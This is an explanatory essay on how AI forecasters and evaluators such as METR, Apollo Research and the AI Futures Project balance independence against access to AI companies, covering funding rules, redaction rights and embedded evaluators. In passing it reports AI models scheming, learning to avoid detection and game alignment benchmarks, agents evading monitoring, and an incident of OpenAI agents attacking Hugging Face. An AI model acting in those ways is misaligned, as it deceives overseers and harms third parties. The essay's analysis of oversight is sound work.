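# Independence and access: how organisations that forecast and advise on AI deal with AI companies, funders and governments

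## Who forecasts and advises on AI, and whom they depend on

A small number of organisations, most of them young nonprofits, forecast the progress of artificial intelligence, test AI models and advise governments on AI policy. They study the work of a few frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These firms know how good their unreleased models are, how much computing power went into them, and how much of the firms' own research is already done by AI. Outsiders who want such information generally have to get it from the companies, on the companies' terms. The organisations also need money for salaries, and they usually hope that governments will act on their results.

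Each of these needs gives somebody leverage over the organisation. An organisation is independent to the extent that it can reach and publish judgements without control, reward or penalty from those the judgements affect. People in the field disagree about how much independence an organisation should give up for closer access to AI companies.

### Forecasters, evaluators and advisers

Forecasting organisations publish estimates of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Epoch AI works mostly from data. Its staff keep public records of AI models, chips and supercomputers, run standard tests on publicly available models, and write short analyses of the trends. They hold varied opinions on AI policy, but the organisation makes no official policy recommendations, as its director, Jaime Sevilla, explains in *What is Epoch?* (2025). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led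 by the former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, both forecasts AI capabilities and recommends policies. Its staff wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that illustrates what they recommend to US policymakers.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects other people's forecasts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and others. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one wave of the survey, in which the panel forecast how much AI would speed up AI development.

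Evaluators test a company's models or assess its safety practices from outside. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. One of its measures, the time horizon, rates a model's ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the model can complete. Forecasters rely on this measure. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted METR's future time-horizon results. A flaw in METR's measurements would therefore affect even forecasts by people who have never dealt with an AI company.

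Apollo Research, another evaluator, tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch AI, left Epoch to start Apollo. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Advisory organisations tell governments, companies or the public what to do about AI. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, produces policy research aimed at commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few companies and their lack of public accountability. The groups overlap. Evaluators also give policy advice, and the AI Futures Project both forecasts and advises, so a reader who doubts its advice has a reason to examine its forecasts more closely.

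### Information, money and a hearing

The dependence on companies for information is the hardest to escape, because often no one else can supply it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. Companies that give more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: some would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Computing power and training are also what forecasters most want to know about.

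METR is funded mainly by donations. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text in which companies measure use of their models. According to METR's *Updates*, as of August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, recommended $1,071,000 over two years to set up the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The AI Futures Project gets most of its income from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Funders that provide so much of an organisation's income can influence it without asking for anything, because the staff know that losing them would do harm.

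Other organisations sell their work. Epoch AI combines philanthropic grants with paid research and advice for clients that include Google and the UK government, and uses the profits to subsidise what it publishes for free. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Apollo Research generally asks the companies whose models it tests to pay a market price.

Governments matter because they can act on a forecast or a warning. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on incidents involving AI agents, and Hobbhahn testified there on scheming. The US Federal Trade Commission invited AI Now's leaders to advise it in 2021. An organisation that wants further invitations has a motive to stay useful and agreeable to officials. Governments also pay some of these organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR financially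 and partners with it, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. When Epoch AI works for governments on sensitive topics, its reports sometimes remain unpublished.

### Levels of access

Access means anything a company lets an outsider see or use that the public cannot. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into contact with the model, information about the model, and time. It defines three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, above a baseline of no access before release. Each level includes everything in the level below.

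| Level | Contact with the model | Information from the company | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early access | The public product | What the company publishes | None |
| AL1, "black box" | Queries to the unreleased model, to versions from different points in training and to versions without safety training; the model's raw reasoning text | Topics in and out of the training data, the system prompt, short statements about internal test results, descriptions of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
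| AL2, "grey box" | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities | Detailed test methods, non-public settings and tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white box" | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester specifies | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, rules on employees' use of the model | More than 20 business days |

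Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Log-probabilities show how likely each possible next piece of text was, according to the model. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it runs, and gradients show how a change to each internal setting would change the result. The figure of 20 business days comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside testers have often had much less time than that, and those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

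Charnock and colleagues intended their scale for tests of dangerous abilities, but it also helps to sort out what a forecaster can learn. Forecasters can do a good deal of work with public models alone. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used tests of public models to assess skills that matter for AI research. It found that these skills were improving fast and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure. A forecaster can draw a trend through such results, but the trend leaves out whatever companies have built and not released. Its points may also be too low, because safety filters can hide what a model is able to do and usage limits can keep testers from running enough trials.

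At AL1, the forecaster sees the next point on the trend early. The forecaster can also compare versions of the model from different stages of training to see how an ability grew, and testing a version without safety training helps to show whether the model is refusing a task or can't do it. The results still depend heavily on how skilfully the testers write their prompts.

AL2 reduces the uncertainty about each point. Log-probabilities let testers estimate a model's success rate directly instead of inferring it from a limited number of answers, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. At AL3, testers can check a high score against the training data and the company's own test records, which helps show whether the model had memorised the answers. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on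 a closed commercial model.

Generous access in one respect does not make up for tight limits in another. For example, a large set of internal documents is of little use to a tester with five days to read it. More access also creates risks for the company. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

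Even AL3 mostly concerns a single model, whereas a forecast of AI progress concerns models that do not exist yet. A forecaster would want to know how fast a company's computing power is growing, how many researchers it employs and how much of their work AI has taken over. This is internal information about the whole company, and evaluators have gradually come closer to this kind of access. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models.

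Evaluators get the most access when a company treats them much like employees. In 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team roughly the same laptops, office space and internal tools as its own risk staff. Evaluators who work this way are called embedded evaluators. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Forecasters need such data to estimate the speed of progress as well as its present level.

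The depth of an outsider's access does not fully determine how much they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on this, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best practice in January 2026 was at this level. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible.

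### METR's first pilots

METR's early history shows how little outside testers could see or say in 2023. It began as ARC Evals, a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. That year its staff informally tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI gave the team access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not to the version it launched, and the team could not fine-tune the models. The launched version had improvements relevant to the earlier versions' weaknesses, including the ability to handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require experiments on the final version, with fine-tuning by the testers.

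METR's staff worked under non-disclosure agreements. They had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision to release a model. Some people nevertheless took METR for an auditor. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, a post that was public by November 2024, said that METR had audited neither GPT-4 nor Claude, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A reader who believed that METR was auditing these companies might have taken its silence as reassurance, when METR had no right to disclose its findings.

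### Five senses of independence

Somebody who calls a forecaster or an evaluator independent may mean any of several things, and they do not always go together.

Ownership is the most concrete form of dependence. An AI company might own part of the organisation that judges it, or the organisation and its staff might hold shares in the company. A nonprofit has no shareholders, which rules out the first arrangement but not the second. Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its investors. To protect that purpose, it reserved board seats for directors independent of both the firm and its funders, and gave the first seat to Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

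Fees and donations can create dependence even without ownership, and so can free tokens, which a tester would otherwise have to buy. Rules can limit the effect of a payment without removing it. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the firm accepts no pay that depends on its findings and takes no separate grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. Anthropic's requirements are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

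Editorial control is the final say over what a report concludes and whether it is published. A company can have part of this control through a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove confidential information before publication. In the October 2026 assessment, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important to those conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

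Personal ties include past and future jobs, friendships, romantic relationships and shared offices. They are harder to list and to end than payments. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

How outsiders see the organisation also matters, because an honest report does little good if the people who need it do not believe it. A conflict of interest is a tie that could sway a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider would think could sway it. UK AISI, the British government's evaluator, says one benefit of independent testing is that it removes "real or perceived conflicts or biases".

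METR has some of these kinds of independence and lacks others. It has no shareholders, takes no cash from AI companies, and has real but incomplete editorial freedom. Its personal ties make it less independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure, praises its candour, and flatly concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that bind accountants, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. This argument is about structure, so someone could accept all of it and still think a particular METR finding is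 correct. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which would be true even if METR's staff had no friends at the company.

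## The case for staying outside AI companies

An organisation could avoid most of the problems that SE Gyges sees at METR by taking neither money nor confidential information from AI companies. A company that disliked its findings would have no funding or access to withdraw. The organisation would know less than an insider, but no contract would limit what it could publish, and anyone could check its conclusions against the public evidence it used.

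Organisations that favour staying outside AI companies refuse different things. The AI Now Institute has a rule about what money it accepts. The head of the AI Futures Project turned down a contract that would have limited what he could say.

### AI Now's rule on money

The AI Now Institute has accepted no corporate donations since mid-2022, when it began to operate as an independent organisation. It says it refuses them because corporate donors include "the tech industry we aim to hold accountable". Its money comes from foundations, which generally do not tie their grants to particular projects. The institute says it does not let its funders or the institutions it has been affiliated with choose its research topics or influence its findings.

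General grants give the staff more freedom than project grants, because a foundation that dislikes one piece of work cannot withdraw funding from that piece alone. It can still decline to renew the whole grant, so the rule moves AI Now's dependence from companies to foundations. This is an improvement for an institute that criticises companies, since a foundation usually has less to lose from the criticism, unless its own donors hold stakes in AI companies.

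Other policy organisations have similar rules. GovAI, which researches AI governance, does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations, and most of its money has come from Open Philanthropy. CFG, a European policy organisation, accepts no "primary funding" from governments or corporations, which leaves room for smaller sums. These rules cover only money, and METR, which also refuses companies' cash, signs agreements that let them redact its reports.

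AI Now's subjects make it easier for the institute to keep its distance from AI companies. Researchers can learn a good deal about commercial surveillance and market power from products, contracts and public records. Those sources would be much less useful for predicting what next year's models will be able to do.

### Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. He told a US Senate subcommittee, in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely about the industry.

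When he left in 2024, OpenAI offered him an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who had seen the terms, reported that they forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who declined to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces part of the clause, which covered disparaging statements to any third party that were "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A forecaster who signed it could hardly have explained in public why they mistrusted the company.

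Kokotajlo did not sign. The encyclopedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts the equity at risk at about $2 million, and he estimated that it made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He eventually kept it. In a reply that appears in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. OpenAI then promised to release former employees from such one-sided agreements.

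The episode is good evidence that a frontier AI company has used money to discourage criticism. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined and could not reveal its secrets. He also kept his equity, so at least as of May 2024 he had a financial stake in a company whose future he was forecasting.

### How the AI Futures Project works

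*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the project's best-known forecast, is a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. It has two endings, a race and a slowdown. Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined its rivals three to nine months behind. They wrote the story period by period until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

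AI 2027 drew on trends in public data, the record of the team's earlier forecasts, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises. In each exercise, 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out a crisis that begins in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Apart from Kokotajlo's old job, none of this required an access agreement with an AI company. The team also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

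Staff at the AI Futures Project did have contact with people from AI companies, however. The project lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among past participants in its exercises, and its chief operating officer at the time also helped to manage an AI venture fund. In its current account of its funding, the project names its main sources of income but states no rule against taking money from AI companies or having contact with their employees. Its distance from the companies therefore seems to be a habit rather than a published rule like AI Now's. Informal contact has an advantage over a formal agreement because no single company can end all of it, but readers cannot tell how much of a forecast came from such conversations.

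### Gyges's argument about METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of employees. He committed Anthropic to doing this and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and have its powers behind them. Gyges argued that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because its ties to the company are too close, its staff is too small, and Anthropic can end its access at will. Gyges also objected to METR's free tokens and the sources of its donations.

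METR disclosed the ties, so the dispute is about their effect. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes a similar charge against effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has supported much of the work on AI safety. Defenders of evaluators reply that few people outside the industry have the necessary expertise, and that financial regulators recruit from banks for the same reason.

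METR's published work gives some evidence that its staff can disagree with Anthropic despite friendships there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Still, this is a single case, and METR agreed with the company on the larger question. The rules for accountants that Gyges invokes also exist because readers never see the criticisms that an auditor softened or left out, and published disagreements can't resolve that problem.

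Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees, only a few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person. It was enough to answer one well-defined question, whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, with a wide margin of error, but would not be enough to monitor a company of that size day to day.

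A small team also has to depend on the company's own information. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. Gyges accepts that METR could hire more people but thinks the stakes are too high to wait.

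The hardest premise to answer is that Anthropic can end METR's access at will, which it could not do with supervision required by law. METR's staff know this whether or not Anthropic ever ends their access. Companies also decide what outside investigators may examine. After about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI let METR investigate. Kokotajlo told the Senate that METR could examine only one of several incidents and had six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

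Companies also have a say over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation before METR signed off on it. In its later assessment of Anthropic, METR could at least disclose important redactions. This puts some pressure on a company to redact less, but it gives METR no right to continued access.

Whether Gyges's conclusion follows depends on what a check has to do. METR is not a check if that requires the power to stop the company or compel it to answer, and having more staff or fewer friends at Anthropic would not change this. But it has already published judgements unwelcome to the company, which would qualify it under a looser definition. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors suggests the stricter one, which is why Gyges's criticism is a strong objection to that comparison.

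### The objection that evaluation lends companies legitimacy

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything, think that evaluators do harm even when their findings are correct. They argue that testing a model for dangerous abilities is useful only if somebody will stop a model that fails. They knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to block or delay a model. In their view, evaluators have drawn money and talent away from the effort to pass laws that would allow dangerous models to be stopped.

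The campaigners also think that evaluators put the burden of proof on the wrong side. At present, a company may go ahead unless someone shows that its model is dangerous. Because leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and disagree widely about how likely that is, the campaigners conclude that companies should have to prove their research safe before continuing. Tests of dangerous abilities cannot supply that proof, since a tester may have failed to find the danger.

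Meanwhile, the campaigners say, the company controls the access, timing and confidentiality terms, and gains respectability because it can point to the reputable people who test its models. If those testers raise no alarm, officials may assume that nothing is urgently wrong. Even a truthful report can have this effect. An official who learns that today's model cannot help with a certain kind of attack may worry less about AI in general, and regret it when a later model can.

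Defenders of evaluation reply that the campaigners have the order of events wrong. They argue that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist than tests nobody knows how to run, and that once evaluators have worked out the methods, a law need only require companies to cooperate. They say evaluators helped bring about laws that have already passed, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They also cite the history of American drug regulation. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, the government built on earlier laws by requiring manufacturers to prove that new drugs were safe and effective.

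These replies weaken the claim that evaluation crowds out regulation. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about the burden of proof, because the existence of AI laws does not show that any company has had to hold back a model after an outsider's finding. The drug example also partly supports the campaigners, since the burden moved to manufacturers only after people had been harmed.

The charge about legitimacy is harder to settle. Campaigners say that an evaluator's silence reassures officials, but their evidence is largely their own experience of talking to officials. Such misunderstandings do happen, and METR has had to explain publicly that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. An evaluator cannot control how a company's press office or an official uses its name, but it can reduce the risk of being misunderstood by stating prominently what it did not test and what it could not say.

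### What outsiders miss

Outsiders learn many things later than AI company employees do. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Buck guessed that an employee's private information was about as useful as knowing what outsiders would know in two and a half months. This is a rough personal estimate, although the company employees Buck asked tended to give similar answers. Buck talks to AI company researchers frequently, so most outsiders are probably further behind.

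Some past delays were much longer. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, and it kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months. Buck and Anders think outsiders miss even more about how companies train models to behave well and how managers respond to evidence that a model is misbehaving. But employees see mainly their own company's secrets, and outsiders can learn much about how other models work by studying those whose weights are public.

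The disadvantages of staying outside AI companies may be growing. Buck and Anders expect a company to become more secretive if AI speeds up its research so much that it pulls ahead, because it will feel less pressure to release its models. METR's assessment suggests that the speedup, at least, has begun. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. At that rate, a delay of two and a half months hides as much progress as five months did before. METR also needed private documents to reach its view on the early-warning threshold, so an organisation that refused all confidential access could not have made the same criticism with the same confidence.

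Companies can also dismiss outsiders as uninformed, and outsiders who have not seen the internal data will struggle to prove otherwise. Kokotajlo and colleagues could cite experience at OpenAI, but it dates from 2024 or earlier and becomes less useful each year. Their main answer is to make predictions concrete enough for anyone to judge later, whatever the forecaster knew at the time.

Those who favour distance also doubt that private access helps anyone except the person who gets it. Anthropic's redactions, for example, kept much of METR's key evidence from the public. Kokotajlo therefore asked the Senate for much greater transparency across the industry. The campaigners against evaluation add that their case for a ban rests on experts' public warnings, so it doesn't depend on secret information.

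This defence works well for someone deciding whether AI companies need stricter laws, but less well for a forecaster estimating how good unreleased models are. Buck, who works outside the companies, thinks outsiders still know enough to make reasonable decisions. He expects this to change, with companies being most secretive when the information matters most.

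## The case for working with AI companies, unpaid or at a market price

Buck expects AI companies to become most secretive when their information matters most. If that happens, outsiders may learn the important facts too late to use them. Many evaluators therefore think that somebody independent has to get access inside the companies, accept some limits on publication, and tell the public as much as those limits allow. METR and Apollo Research both do this. METR refuses payment from the companies, while Apollo generally asks for a market price.

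### What evaluators want to see

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers three questions on which outsiders could make little progress. One is about alignment, meaning whether a company's models act on aims that nobody intended. METR would review the company's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. A model that loses reward whenever someone catches it misbehaving may learn to behave well, or it may only learn to avoid detection, and it could get the same score on a public test either way. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training simply taught their models to game the alignment benchmarks that the companies report. Someone who can look at the training data and at earlier versions of the model has a better chance of finding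 out.

METR also wants to know whether AI agents working inside a company could get away with serious harm. That depends on how the company monitors them, and a company has good reason not to describe the gaps in its monitoring publicly in detail. METR's remaining question, which it studied at Anthropic, is how much AI is speeding up a company's own progress.

Companies also have a reason to give evaluators access. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, so it shows that information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Readers then trust the evaluator's judgement instead of the company's, which helps them only if the evaluator is competent and free to disagree.

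Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote that essay in a personal capacity, warns against expecting too much of such judgements. An auditor checks definite claims against an agreed standard, but AI companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature, and that the field can't develop standards while it relies on opaque judgement. If so, access is valuable mainly because it lets an evaluator publish evidence, and a company's right to remove that evidence matters more than how many of its internal systems the evaluator may use.

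### METR's rules on money

METR, which judges AI companies, takes no money from them. It also bans gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, including donations that an employee only directs, such as those made through a fund. The ban seems to be fairly new. In what appears to be an earlier appeal to donors, METR was willing to accept gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

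METR's donors now include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Schmidt Sciences, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says independent funding has been crucial for pursuing the most promising research directions and helps to keep its research accurate. A company that pays for a study of one model has already chosen the subject, and an evaluator busy with such studies may never get to subjects its clients would rather avoid.

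The rules make it harder for METR to hire. The companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies, and it has to compete with their fast-rising pay. In its November 2025 appeal to donors, METR (2025) described hiring as the main constraint on its work and said that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. It added that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in the following year. The $71 million in commitments it had raised by August 2026 must have eased the problem considerably.

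### What METR may publish

METR wrote down its current approach to risk assessment in October 2026, and its November reports on Anthropic show how the terms work in practice.

The company has the right to remove non-public information, and Anthropic used that right heavily in the October assessment. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers' work. The reason is believable, and people who worry about a race between AI companies might even welcome it. But the details that would help a competitor catch up are often the ones a forecaster needs.

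METR may disclose that the company has used this right. A reader can then tell an edited report from a complete one.

METR may also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what the company removed. In the October assessment, METR went further and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered. Much of the missing evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

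Finally, METR has committed to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and to disclosing in its reports any that remain. It set this rule for itself, so it doesn't need a company's consent.

These terms are much better than those METR accepted a few months before. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and written answers to a questionnaire. Its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post.

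A review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also came under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's conduct, though the reviewers knew about the veto while they were writing. A veto also distorts the public record in a way that no published review can reveal, because a blocked review would be missing from it. Under the newer terms, readers at least learn that something has been removed.

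Confidential access probably also makes it harder for METR to check its own conclusions, because some of its staff cannot know what their colleagues have learned. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. The levels cover METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding, as well as access to unreleased models.

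### Apollo's rules on money

Apollo Research wants evaluation to grow into a profession modelled on larger and older industries, in which evaluators earn a fair price for their work. It presents this as the best arrangement until the field reaches a state in which "other mechanisms may be promising". In November 2025 it published four rules to keep these payments from affecting its results.

The ban on pay that depends on the findings stops a company from offering a larger fee for a favourable report.

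The ban on separate grants and investments stops a company from adding a generous research grant to an ordinary fee. It also covers organisations that Apollo expects to evaluate later, so a company cannot avoid the ban by giving the grant first.

Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. This addresses shares that an employee may have kept from an earlier job, but not the interest that all staff have in Apollo's sales.

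Apollo's last rule is to refuse work that would lead to its research being misrepresented. This is the broadest of the four rules and the hardest for an outsider to check, because Apollo itself has to judge what counts as misrepresentation.

Apollo is also more cautious than Cotra about publishing. It starts every new project at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to lower the level has to justify it. Apollo says some of its research could be risky in the wrong hands, which is plausible for a firm that studies how models deceive their developers. But this rule may keep some of Apollo's evidence private even when the client doesn't object to publishing it.

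### What each side can say against the other

The main objection to Apollo's model is that its rules protect only one contract at a time. A company that dislikes a report can pay the agreed fee in full and hire somebody else next year, as a business can with its auditors. Apollo's staff know this, and no rule about contingent fees changes it. Evaluators who compete for clients may also be tempted to make their tests quicker or gentler. Apollo seems aware of this danger, as it has committed to acting against a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, but one firm can't do much about it if the companies prefer easier tests.

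Apollo's reasoning in turn implies an objection to METR's model. Evaluation is a cost of building dangerous technology, and when donors cover it, charitable money goes to a task that some of the world's richest companies could pay for. Relying on donations also limits the supply of evaluations. Frontier AI companies release new models every few months, but a field funded by donations can grow only as fast as its donors choose. Free work by a respected nonprofit may also make it harder for other evaluators to charge enough to survive.

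The two sides also differ over what counts as payment. Companies give METR large amounts of free model use, which METR uses for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and charging for this would be like charging an auditor to look at the accounts. But when METR uses free tokens for its own engineering, or for research unconnected with an evaluation of the company that supplied them, it saves money it would otherwise have to spend, so the tokens are economically a gift. Apollo's rule against other grants from companies it evaluates would arguably forbid such a gift, at least in spirit.

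METR acknowledged the difficulty in its appeal to donors, saying that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and giving continued free access for research as an example. But it describes the free tokens as "significant" without giving their value, so readers cannot compare them with its donations. The size matters because an evaluator could easily give up a small subsidy but would have to plan around the loss of a large one. METR could reduce the problem by publishing the tokens' value, or by paying for those it does not use in evaluations.

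On balance, METR's arrangement gives a company less financial leverage, because no company can cut METR's salary budget by taking its business elsewhere. Apollo's arrangement has the advantage that the payment is explicit, so readers can allow for it. Both organisations need a company's consent for access.

### Embedded evaluators, September to November 2026

OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of scheming, deception, offensive hacking and several other abilities. Amodei's pledge in September 2026 extended outside scrutiny from a company's models to the company itself. In the passage that SE Gyges quotes, embedded evaluators are to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the resulting models.

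Amodei called this the key step in verifying any "pacing" commitment, a promise to slow AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Rivals and governments could not easily confirm these reports from outside, and a company that doubts its rivals have slowed has a strong reason not to slow down.

Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a looser promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which an ordinary test under an ordinary contract could satisfy.

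The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, tried to pin the companies down. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Charles Foster of METR. It asks all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators and sets five conditions:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any reward depend on their findings.
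- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and can publish their methods, findings and evidence. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
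- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would continue even after such conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

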